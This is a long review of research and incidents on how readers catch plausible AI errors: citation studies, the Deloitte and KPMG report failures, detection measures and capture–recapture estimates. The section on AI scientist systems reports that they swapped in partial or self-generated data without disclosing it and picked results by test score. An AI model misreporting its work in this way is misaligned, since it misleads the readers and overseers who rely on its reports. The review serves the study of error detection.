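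| Invented page, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented numerical data | 1 | 0 |
| Invented or wrongly defined terms | 1 | 0 |

Three other types of hallucination, not in the inventory, were each mentioned by two or three experts. So no more than three of the ten experts commented unprompted on any specific type.

These readers were good at noticing when an answer clashed with their understanding. One asked what a diffractive optic is, was told that it works through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffraction, and objected at once that only diffraction belongs on that list. But a false journal name or DOI doesn't contradict anything a reader understands about the subject. While the researchers were developing the inventory, the system cited page 13 of a ten-page article, an error that would stand out only to a reader who remembered the article's length. Only one of the ten experts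 set out to check the citations. Another found a false one by chance because it garbled the expert's own name.

All ten experts compared answers with their papers and paid close attention to numbers, tables and equations, but they didn't check the references in the same way. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the experts didn't know that models invent citations, and that checking citations would have taken too long in a two-hour session.

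The increase from one expert to nine can't all be attributed to the inventory, because the experts were also reading the answers for a second time, and no group read them twice without it. The count is also uncertain, because the table lists eight additional experts for citations while the text names only five. The study counts experts rather than errors, so it can't give a detection rate. The experts made no new reports of invented data when they used the inventory. The answers may have contained little of it, or the experts may still have missed it.

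### Do people trust fluent answers too much?

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) blame polished writing for missed errors. Three members of their research team evaluated answers from four chatbots over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. Two other members then looked for patterns in the answers and evaluations.

In the last round, some questions were about things that don't exist, such as a UNESCO Charter on AI Education. Google's Gemini correctly answered that the charter didn't exist, then listed the changes it had supposedly brought. None of the three evaluators reported the contradiction. Elsewhere they gave good scores to answers with dead or irrelevant links, and often wanted more detail than the question required. They also disagreed. When an answer about a train journey left out the timetable, one evaluator gave it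 the lowest score for relevance, another a middling one, and the third full marks without comment.

Oliveira and colleagues conclude that readers miss errors because the answers are fluent, long and well referenced. That may well be true, but their study can't establish it, since they never varied an answer's fluency while keeping its errors the same. Longer answers also contain more claims, and a tired reader will miss some of them however they are written. The researchers describe the evaluation as demanding and shortened each round for that reason. They also report no detection rates. Their most useful result is probably that communication researchers missed some errors even when looking for problems.

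### Citations that few people open

A list of references can reassure readers who never look at it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten of their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one, and some saw five. The citations were bracketed numbers that showed a web address when hovered over. For some participants, the addresses came from a search for the answer, and for others, from earlier participants' unrelated questions.

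On a ten-point scale, average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. According to the paper's abstract, trust rose even when the citations were random. In the regression behind this claim, the estimated effect was 0.39 points for relevant citations and 0.27 points lower for random ones, which leaves an increase of only about 0.13 points. The ratings varied so widely that a difference of this size could easily be chance.

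The 0.27 gap is also odd, because random and relevant citations looked identical until someone hovered over them, and participants did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. Checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55. They were too few, and their ratings too close to the rest, to explain the whole gap. Differences between the groups of participants probably explain part of it, and could have affected the other comparisons too.

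Participants who checked a citation also trusted the answer less. Ding and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people check what they already distrust. Their data fit that explanation at least as well as the alternative, that people lost trust because they found bad sources. After checking a random citation, participants trusted the chatbot's later answers no less than before. The researchers didn't score the answers for accuracy, so nobody can tell whether the extra trust was misplaced.

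The low rate of checking is the firmer result, and a small study of newer systems also found little checking. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even on ChatGPT, where the students checked most often, they hovered over only about 22% of the references and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, but they had been told to judge accuracy, and people who haven't been might well check less.

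### What explanations and sources do to judgement

The best evidence on whether readers reject wrong answers comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025). (This is a different Kim from the one who classified models' persistent errors.) In a preregistered experiment, 308 people answered yes-or-no and either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Before answering each question, they saw an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta.

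Each person answered eight questions. Theta was right on half of them, and its answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. For the explanations, the researchers had ChatGPT argue for both the right answer and the wrong one. They took the sources from Perplexity, an AI search engine.

The paper reports how often people agreed with Theta. Treating a wrong answer as the signal and disagreement as detection turns these figures into sensitivity and criterion:

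| What Theta showed | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Answer and sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The negative values in the first two rows mean that people rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones. The researchers had deliberately kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so intuition usually favoured the wrong answer, and the result doesn't apply to readers in general. But it does show that when a false claim is more plausible than the truth, judging by plausibility is less accurate than guessing at random.

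Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept whatever Theta told them. With or without sources, adding an explanation raised the criterion c by about 0.25, while the changes in d′ were small enough to be due to chance. People who saw an explanation were also more confident, and without sources, the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a correct answer fell from 71% to 28%. This is better evidence than Oliveira and colleagues' that well-written text makes people less wary, because the answer was the same with and without the explanation.

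Adding sources mainly helped people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, although a d′ of 0.15 is still close to guessing. Sources raised sensitivity (d′) by about 0.5 without an explanation and 0.3 with one, but made little difference to the criterion, people's overall tendency to trust or doubt the outputs.

One reason for the small gain is that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, and only 45 did so every time they could. When people clicked, they rejected 37% of the wrong answers and 18% of the correct ones. When sources were available but they didn't click, they rejected 24% and 25%. This puts d′ at about 0.6 with clicking and about 0 without. More careful people may click more often, so clicking may not explain the whole difference.

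Even participants who clicked on a source accepted 63% of the wrong answers. The sources were real, relevant, and generally accurate, but some participants may have opened a page without finding the relevant passage. Sources might help less, or falsely reassure readers, when the citations are misgrounded like those in the legal research tools. The experiment didn't deliberately include any such citations.

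In the study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One, about Brazil, began with yes but then contradicted that answer by putting Brazil's population at 213 million and South America's at 430 million, which is about half. People rejected 30% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations, compared with 17% of those with consistent ones. This fits the idea that inventions are easier to catch when their details conflict, though people still accepted about 70% of the answers that their own explanations contradicted. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so the three questions may differ from the other nine in other ways.

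### Grounded against ungrounded answers

Theta generated all its answers by the same procedure, whether or not the sources appeared on the screen. The experiment therefore measures how showing sources affects readers, not whether a grounded model makes errors that are harder to notice. There seems to be no published experiment in which readers look for errors in one model's answers with and without grounding.

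*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. In the study, 21 crowd workers saw pairs of answers to the same question and chose the one they trusted more. For two thirds of the questions, a system wrote one answer from relevant passages, while the other came from a model's memory alone. For the rest, one answer covered several aspects of the topic and the other covered only one. The workers then saw each pair again with an explanation of where the answers came from or what they left out.

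At first, the workers favoured the better answer in only 84 of 300 comparisons. The other 216 may include ties, because the five-point scale let workers trust both answers equally. Still, readers who saw only the text showed little sign of recognising which answer was backed by documents. Some said they preferred an answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice.

With the explanations, the better answer won 165 times. But these explanations left the workers little to work out. One version told them that an answer from memory had "no traceable origin", so their new choice may show only that they believed the label. Łajewska and Balog also measured trust rather than error detection. An answer from memory can be entirely correct, and the workers never had to find an error in either answer.

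## What has gone unnoticed in finance and science reporting?

People in a reading experiment know they are being asked to judge what they read. People who read a consultant's report or a research paper at work usually have less reason to look for errors, and nobody tells them afterwards what they missed. Most workplace evidence therefore comes from failures that somebody eventually exposed. In a few cases, the records show which checks missed the errors and which caught them.

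### The right company, the wrong column

Company accounts offer many ways to be wrong with a realistic figure. Suppose a retailer's 2025 annual report contains these lines, in millions of dollars:

| | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2,900 | 2,600 |
| Operating income | 290 | 208 |
| Net income | 203 | 143 |

An analyst asks a model for the 2025 operating margin, which is operating income divided by revenue. The right answer is 10.0%. The model could go wrong in at least four ways:

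| Error | The model's answer | What the filing shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong year | 208 / 2,600 = 8.0% | Both figures come from the 2024 column |
| Wrong line item | 203 / 2,900 = 7.0% | 203 is net income |
| Wrong unit | USD 290,000 / USD 2.9 million = 10.0% | The amounts are in millions, not thousands |
| Invented subtotal | "Adjusted operating income" of 319 / 2,900 = 11.0% | There is no such line |

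The analyst accepts any margin between 2% and 15% as plausible for a retailer, so all four answers pass. Anyone who knows that the chain has hundreds of shops would know from the amounts in the third answer that it is wrong.

The wrong-year answer is the hardest to catch. Its margin is ordinary, its arithmetic is correct, and an analyst who searches the filing for "208" will find it on the operating income line. The analyst will notice the error only by checking the column heading.

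The invented subtotal resembles an invented answer to one of the trap questions in Roig's tests, which asked about things the documents didn't contain. Those documents described made-up people and organisations, so the rates of invented answers may not carry over to company filings. But filings can be very long, and length sometimes made a large difference to those rates. At its best setting, GLM 4.7 invented answers to 16% of the trap questions with 32,000 tokens of documents, 10% with 128,000 and 47% with 200,000.

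### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a computer system that automates penalties for people on income support. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited works that don't exist and misquoted a court. The government later released much of the correspondence, so the failure is unusually well documented.

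Six footnotes cited specific pages of *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*, a 2021 book attributed to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford. She never wrote it, though she has written about the rule of law and the named publisher has published her work. A reference to an article by Terry Carney gave the correct author, journal, year, volume and issue but the wrong title. The report also attributed a statement about the burden of proof to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a judge's orders, which contain no such paragraphs.

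The model that made these errors had been given real material. In a letter released by Australia's Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte explained that, at the end of the project, its team had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool running GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o to shorten an existing summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. For the citations, Deloitte said, the team supplied the full source list. Deloitte didn't say what was on the list, so outsiders can't tell which references the model invented and which it garbled.

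At least two groups of people looked at the references before publication. In an email released by DEWR (2025), an official listed twelve formatting problems on 1 July, three days before the date of the final report. Nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers. The invented works were probably already in the draft, because the footnotes mentioned in the email match those in the published version, such as 41 and 47, which share a link in both, as do 134 and 138. The official had evidently tried links as far as footnote 138, but the references to the invented works had no links.

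Deloitte's staff were the other group. In the letter of 2 September, Deloitte wrote that its staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but not all. Six weeks later, in an apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both accounts could be true if the review was hasty. If staff compared the references with their sources and still missed the false ones, the errors were hard to catch, but the case shows little about that if they only skimmed the list.

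Chris Rudge, who did catch them, teaches law at the University of Sydney, where Crawford is a colleague. He told Above the Law he knew at once that her book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret". This plausibility check worked because he knew Crawford's publications well enough to spot the model's error. According to The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte’s government-funded report written with AI*, he contacted the *Australian Financial Review* after realising that Deloitte had used colleagues' books to support conclusions that didn't fit their work.

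The newspaper sent its first questions on 22 August. In a draft statement that day, Deloitte said that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources", and it told the department by letter that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the newspaper reported the false court quotation, which was in the body of the text, after somebody had compared it with the judge's orders. The case number Deloitte had given belonged to an unrelated migration case.

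Deloitte's first corrections suggest that it was looking for real sources to fit existing claims. It replaced all six references to Crawford's nonexistent book with references to one chapter she had co-written for a different book, and gave no page numbers. It replaced an invented article on social security by Carolyn Adams with a real one by her on the office of the Information Commissioner. Looking up the two replacements would confirm that they exist, but not that they support what Deloitte had written. Deloitte also corrected the title of Carney's article, but the newspaper pointed out in its enquiry that he argued against the kind of system Deloitte had cited him to support. Deloitte replied that this reading was misguided.

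### Looking up every reference

The department then checked the references one by one and marked about a third of the entries in the final report for further review. Many of the problems were small, such as a missing co-author or a wrong year, but officials couldn't find several of the works at all.

Even this check missed errors, apparently because officials approved a reference once they found its title. Deloitte had cited a Commonwealth Ombudsman report five times as number 3 of 2017, when it was number 2. Officials flagged the reference three times and marked it accurate twice. They also approved citations that placed the same Carney article in two different journals, one in each of Deloitte's two documents.

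GPTZero later ran its citation checker on the report and classed 19 of the 141 citations as hallucinated, with a historian confirming the results.

In a letter released by DEWR (2025), the department complained that Deloitte had never told it AI had caused the errors. It demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587. According to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), the whole contract was worth A$440,000 and the Finance Department learned of the errors from the media. Deloitte stood by its findings and recommendations throughout.

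### KPMG's examples of AI at work

In October 2025, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report on customer service. It described how well-known organisations were using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The report stayed online for about eight months before GPTZero exposed its errors in June 2026.

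InternetUA's *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes three of the false examples:

| Organisation | What KPMG claimed | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Emirates | Its chatbot Sara changes bookings by itself | Sara is a mobile assistant from 2023 that can't change bookings |
| UBS | AI agents work in investment advice and risk management | The bank called this factually incorrect |
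| Swiss Federal Railways | Passengers plan trips with an AI tool that reduces their carbon footprint | The railway denied it |

None of these claims would surprise a reader. A large bank may well be trying out AI agents in risk management, and Emirates does have an assistant called Sara, so a quick search would seem to support KPMG's account. GPTZero blames an AI search tool that took its task too literally and found autonomous agents where there were none. If so, the tool failed as retrieval systems do when they answer from related documents that lack the necessary facts.

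The references also mixed true and false parts. According to GPTZero's count, quoted by Going Concern, a news site for accountants, only 5 of the 45 citations accurately pointed to a real source. Another 28 gave a real source a reworded title or false details, and 12 were too vague to judge.

GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* explains that the company found the KPMG report through an automated search for reports with false citations. But a bad citation doesn't prove that the claim attached to it is false. The *Financial Times* verified the errors, and according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*, all the organisations named disputed the claims. A bank knows whether it uses AI agents, so a reporter can check such a claim by asking the bank, even when no document settles the question.

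It is less clear who at KPMG reviewed the report. A spokesperson quoted in The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* said the firm expects its people to validate AI content and verify independent sources. That describes KPMG's policy, not what happened in this case. The firm removed the report and started its own investigation.

By then, ChatGPT and Gemini had picked up some of the false claims, according to InternetUA. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, calls these "secondary hallucinations". They make later errors harder to catch, because someone who checks a chatbot's claim about UBS may find a KPMG report that confirms it. Invented papers that are listed in Google Scholar cause the same problem.

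### The cases that nobody has caught

There are other known cases besides Deloitte's Australian report and KPMG's. In November, Fortune (2025) reported fabricated research in a Deloitte health report for a Canadian province. The Next Web lists a withdrawn EY report on loyalty programmes and a national AI policy that South Africa withdrew over at least six of its 67 academic citations. OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, adds four reports that PwC published between 2024 and 2026.

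These cases can't show how common such errors are, because nobody knows how likely a flawed report is to be exposed. If the chance is 50%, there is on average one hidden case for every known one, and if it is 5%, there are 19. In October 2025, the Finance Department asked Deloitte how it had assured itself that its other work didn't contain similar undetected errors.

The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Rudge caught Deloitte because the model had attributed a book to somebody he knew. GPTZero found the KPMG report with its citation-checking software, which it has a commercial reason to publicise. Both methods find false references. They would miss an operating margin from the wrong year if the filing cited is real, because the citation would pass the check and there would be no misattributed work for anyone to recognise. The large number of exposed cases involving references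 may therefore reflect what people check more than what models get wrong.

KPMG's and Deloitte's reports were also public. An internal memo with the same errors might have only a few readers, none of whom would be looking for mistakes.

### Research on data that the paper doesn't mention

To count hidden errors, researchers need access to everything a system did. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had that access when they tested two *AI scientists*, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. These systems plan a study, write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper. Both were built on models that are now old.

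The researchers invented a task so that the systems couldn't know it from training. Each item was a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determined whether the correct label was "accept" or "reject". The systems had to develop a method for predicting the labels. The researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. A method developed without access to those labels should then not score much above 80% or 70%, so a higher score would suggest that the system had used them.

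Neither system peeked at the test data, but both sometimes failed to use the supplied data as given. In 2 of its 20 runs, Agent Laboratory used only part of the data or generated its own, and neither paper disclosed this. The AI Scientist v2 did much the same in 5 of 20 runs and disclosed it only some of the time. The scores came from real experiments, but the papers that didn't disclose the change falsely presented them as performance on the supplied data.

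Four of The AI Scientist's five altered runs scored between 97% and 100%. Such scores are impossible with so many wrong labels, but someone who read only the paper wouldn't know about the labels and would think the method had beaten the previous best result. Agent Laboratory's run with generated data scored 66%, where the ceiling was 70%. That score would have looked normal even to the researchers, who found the substitution by other means. The reason given in the system's logs for the new dataset was faster training or prototyping.

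The AI Scientist also sometimes made up a dataset at the planning stage when its plan didn't specify which one to use, much as a language model fills in a missing revenue figure.

A paper can also mislead when every number in it is correct. The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory both try several versions of an experiment and use an automatic judge to choose the best. Luo and colleagues gave the judge five candidates and reversed their test scores, so that the one with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist chose that candidate in 49% of trials, up from 0% before the reversal, and Agent Laboratory chose it in 10%, up from 1%. Choosing by test score exaggerates how well a method works, and readers can't see this unless the paper reports the rejected candidates.

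### The paper alone and the full record

Luo and colleagues then measured how much the logs and code helped a checker. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for four flaws: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and selecting results by test score. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it.

With the paper alone, the model caught 47% of the flaws and wrongly flagged 44% of the sound projects. With the logs and code as well, it caught 78% and wrongly flagged 30%. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 74.0%. Converting the rates to d′ shows the change for each flaw:

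| Flaw | d′ with the paper alone | d′ with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Leaked test data | −0.2 | 1.7 |
| Misused metrics | −0.1 | 1.3 |
| Selection by test score | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| All four | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The extra material made the checker better at telling flawed projects from sound ones but did little to change its overall tendency to flag projects. One would expect this when a checker switches from judging plausibility to checking sources.

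Some of the contrast comes from the study's design. Leaks and misused metrics were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted them by hand. For leaks, they describe changing the code and the logs, but not the paper. If the paper stayed the same, it contained no clue, and a checker reading only the paper could do no better than guess. Undisclosed synthetic data wasn't one of the four flaws, so these rates don't show how often a checker would catch it. Even with everything available, the model missed about a fifth of the flaws.

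Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated research. Reviewers now mostly see the finished manuscript, and several papers by AI scientist systems have already passed peer review, with varying amounts of human help.

### Invented market data as evidence

Models also read, and they increasingly act on what they read. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) tested how twelve leading models respond to invented market data. A client asked whether the price of an asset such as Bitcoin would be higher some weeks later. The model could give a prediction with a probability, search the web, or decline because nobody can reliably know. Aggarwal regards declining as the right choice and calls any prediction a commitment.

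The model received a panel of market data before choosing. In one version, Aggarwal replaced the six technical indicators with the same asset's values from an earlier date. In another, he replaced everything except the asset's name and made the numbers consistent with each other. These are context-calibrated fabrications by design, since the asset had every value at some point.

| What the model saw | Commitments, all 12 models | Commitments, three Claude models |
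|---|---|---|
| Small panel, real data | 24.5% | 1.4% |
| Full panel, real data | 37.6% | 40.3% |
| Full panel, indicators replaced | 38.3% | 51.4% |
| Full panel, everything replaced | 36.8% | 40.3% |

The models committed about as often on a panel with no true numbers as on a real one (a difference of 0.8 points, with a 90% interval from −4.5 to +2.7). The paper misleadingly describes the first row as "no panel at all". According to its methods section, the models in that row still received the price, its recent change and two indicators, so comparing against that row shows the effect of adding more data to a small panel.

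The models behind this average also differed widely. Three Claude models account for most of the effect, and two others responded weakly. Another three committed almost every time, whatever they were shown. Four never committed, though one of these mostly produced output the software couldn't read.

In an earlier part of the study, which used 40 questions about share prices, the models committed to a prediction 6.5% of the time with no data, 54.0% with a full panel of data, and only 3.5% when the panel belonged to a different company. They evidently noticed the mismatch and refused to rely on the data, whereas invented data that fitted the asset prompted predictions as often as real data did. The models couldn't have spotted the invented data from the panel alone. A web search might have exposed a false closing price, but the models that committed made their prediction instead of searching.

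The experiment doesn't show that the models would miss the invented numbers if asked to look for them. It also defines commitment loosely, since a model that puts the chance of a rise at 52% counts as committed. When Aggarwal counted only predictions at least 15 points from 50%, the rate with a full panel fell from 54.0% to 7.5%. Still, the predictions were slightly worse than answering "50%" every time.

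Aggarwal also asked the models to classify the question as knowable or unknowable before they acted. This cut commitments from 54.0% to 10.2%, while a similarly long instruction to be thorough and diligent cut them only to 47.6%. For some models, the diligence instruction increased commitments, apparently because they interpreted it as a request to use the data on the panel.

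## How can detectability be measured and improved?

Most hallucination scores report only the errors that an evaluator found, so a score can improve because the model makes fewer errors or because the evaluator misses more of them. Suppose a model makes 10 errors per 100 claims and the evaluator catches 8. After grounding, the model still makes 10, but they fit their context better and the evaluator catches only 4, so the score falls from 8% to 4%.

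Even a perfect evaluator wouldn't show which errors users miss. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure for this, *error verifiability*, which is whether a model's justifications help people judge if its answers are correct. Its results suggest that as models have become more capable, they have become more persuasive, but their errors have not become easier to detect. This comparison is between models of different capability, so it doesn't show how grounding affects detection.

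### An experiment on grounding

A proper test would have one model answer the same questions, say 300 about company filings, first from memory, then after training on financial texts, and finally with retrieved passages. Checkers would then compare every claim with the filings, including claims that look fine, because otherwise they would miss the most plausible errors. They would also have to look for later corrections to the filings, or they would count a wrong figure as true when the model had copied it faithfully.

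Readers would mark the claims they believe are false. Each reader would see one answer per question, without being told how the model produced it. Citations would reveal which answers used retrieval, so some readers would see every answer without citations, to measure how plausible the errors are. Others would see the answers as a normal user does, to measure how many errors people miss when they have the sources.

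Researchers measuring detectability should not tell readers how many errors to expect. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) shows that doing so can badly mislead when the checker is an AI model. GPT-5.4 scored 0.58 for reporting the right number of errors without a hint, and 0.99 when the prompt revealed the number. Its score for identifying the actual errors was 0.20 both times.

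For each version of the model, the researchers would report the error rate, the readers' sensitivity and criterion, and the number of surviving errors. They would also sort the errors by type before any reader saw them, for example into impossible amounts, figures from the wrong year and invented subtotals. This would separate the three ways in which detection can fall:

| What grounding did | Number of errors of each type | Detection within each type |
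|---|---|---|
| Removed mostly easy errors | Obvious errors fall, subtle ones don't rise | Unchanged |
| Moved errors closer to the truth | Obvious errors fall, subtle ones rise | Unchanged |
| Made readers check less | Unchanged | Falls |

People become less suspicious when errors are rare, so readers could catch a smaller share of a given type of error just because the grounded model makes fewer errors. To rule this out, the researchers could assemble texts with the same share of false claims for every version, say 10 in 100. If readers still missed more figures from the wrong year in the grounded text, the cause would have to be something about the text itself, such as its polish or its citations. The researchers could then run a second round with errors at their natural frequency to measure how many go unnoticed in practice.

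The main obstacle is the amount of checking required. With one reader per error, the researchers would need about 170 errors per version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 60% from one of 45%. A model that makes 3 errors per 100 claims would have to write nearly 5,700 claims to produce 170 errors, and someone would have to check every claim.

### Planting errors

Natural errors can be even rarer. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts compared 1,161 real peer reviews with the papers under review and found only 20 hallucinations. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gives similar reasons for planting errors instead of collecting them: natural ones are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to annotate.

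Planted errors also make it easy to estimate how many genuine errors a reader missed. If a reader catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate is 60%. If the same reader reports 9 genuine errors, the text probably contained 15, of which 6 remain. But this estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to catch as the genuine ones. If the reader actually catches just 30% of the genuine errors, the text contained 30 and 21 remain.

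Some evidence suggests that artificial errors are easier to detect than those a language model makes. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that check references, GPT-5.1 detected 85% of the false references made by altering real ones, but only 66% of those a language model had written. Applying the 85% rate to model-written references would therefore underestimate how many go undetected, giving 15 in 100 instead of 34.

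Belikova and Rykov describe a "semi-natural" compromise, in which researchers collect a model's real errors but set up conditions that make it err more often. For instance, they could remove the page with the revenue figure and keep whatever the model writes instead. The resulting fabrications would be as plausible as the model can make them, though the method favours errors caused by missing documents over errors caused by misreading them.

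Artificial errors are better than naturally occurring ones for testing how citations affect detection, because researchers can insert the same false figure into a plain answer and into one with citations. The figure itself is equally plausible in both, so any difference in detection must come from the surrounding text.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

*Capture–recapture*, a method that biologists use to count animals, can estimate the missed errors without planting any. It needs two reviewers who work independently. Suppose one finds 12 errors and the other 10, with 6 in common. The first reviewer found 6 of the second reviewer's 10 errors, or 60%. If that reviewer finds 60% of all errors, the 12 must be 60% of the total, so the total is 20:

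estimated total = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together they found 16 different errors, which leaves 4. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, lay out the same calculation for software inspection as a table with one unknown cell:

| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 6 | 6 |
| First reviewer missed it | 4 | 4 (estimated) |

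The estimate for the unknown cell, the errors both reviewers missed, is 6 × 4 / 6 = 4. It is fragile because the numbers are so small. If each reviewer had found the same number of errors but they had shared 5 instead of 6, the estimate would be 7, and if they had shared 7, it would be about 2.

A more serious problem for plausible fabrications is that the method assumes all errors are equally easy to catch. Suppose two reviewers check a report with 10 obvious errors, which each reviewer catches 90% of the time, and 10 plausible ones, which each catches 20% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 11 errors, and they share 8.5, nearly all of them obvious. The formula gives a total of about 14. The reviewers have found 13.5 between them, so they conclude that they missed less than one error, when they actually missed 6.5, almost all of them plausible. The estimate is too low because their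 strong agreement on the obvious errors makes them look more thorough than they were.

Tests on real documents show the same tendency. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) used specifications with 15 to 29 known defects, mostly genuine mistakes that researchers had put back. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough. With three, even the version they recommend, which allows for some defects being easier to find than others, typically gave estimates that were 27% too low.

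False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, compare them to the "ghost" animals that biologists record by misreading a genetic sample and then never catch again. If the two reviewers in the first example had each also flagged two true claims, with none in common, the formula would give 14 × 12 / 6 = 28 errors. Someone therefore has to check each reported error against its source before counting it. More reviewing can also reverse the bias. *Evaluation of capture recapture models*, which used naturally occurring defects in students' project documents, found estimates too low after one inspection and too high after two.

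Replacing the human reviewers with two AI models probably makes the underestimate worse, since models tend to miss the same things. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged 84 items that another model had confidently got wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121. A person's errors aren't necessarily independent of a model's either. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that hospitals should measure how often a clinician and a model fail on the same case, but such audits have to be very large. In its example, a pair whose errors are independent would pass the proposed test in 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

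### Sampling the claims that passed

A simpler way to estimate the missed errors is to draw claims at random from those that passed review and check each one against its source. This requires no assumption about how easy the errors are to notice. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) works out the guarantees such samples can give. If 100 random claims contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% (with 95% confidence), or 300 errors among 10,000 accepted claims. Lowering that limit to 0.3% takes about 1,000 checks with no errors found.

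*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) used this approach because its experts had otherwise audited only questions the software had flagged. They checked 100 accepted claims, including 11 that AI judges had disputed. Disputed claims made up less than 4% of all accepted claims, so the researchers had to give them less weight than their share of the sample. If the experts had found four errors, all in disputed claims, the unweighted miss rate would be 4% and the weighted estimate 1.3%.

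Organisations that want to catch errors, and not only count them, will usually check the most suspicious claims first. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among the claims that nobody reviews:

remaining error rate = π × (1 − R) / (1 − b)

Here π is the original error rate, b is the share of claims under review and R is the share of errors among them. Suppose 5% of claims are false, and reviewers check the most suspicious 20%, which contain 60% of the errors. Then 2.5% of the unreviewed claims are false. If reviewers choose claims by how odd they look, they will find the odd errors and let the plausible ones through, so they should always check some claims at random.

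### Labels that show confidence

Many developers would rather help every reader a little than pay for audits. One option is a *factuality indicator*, such as a label showing how confident the chatbot is. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several designs on 5,151 American adults in *When Should I Trust This?* Each person looked at a screenshot of one chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds. The answer was about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and was either right or wrong. One wrong answer recommended a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

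People rated the correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63. Given the spread of the ratings, a correct answer would get a higher rating than a wrong one only about 55% of the time. A confidence indicator influenced ratings about as much as correctness did, with answers averaging 3.77 when the indicator was high and 3.62 when it was low.

The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so the experiment doesn't show how much an accurate indicator would help. It does show that the harm from an inaccurate one could be as large as the benefit from the reader's own judgement. Participants saw the source icons in a screenshot and couldn't open them, so the study tested only the effect of how sources look. In interviews, people disagreed about what "85% confident" means. Some took it as the chance that the answer is right, others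 as the share of the answer that is right. One person thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again.

Telling a checker to check more carefully also has limits. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two AI reviewers given an ordinary prompt found 12% of 145 known errors in manuscripts. With a prompt that stressed verification, they found 22%.

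### Passages, explanations and time

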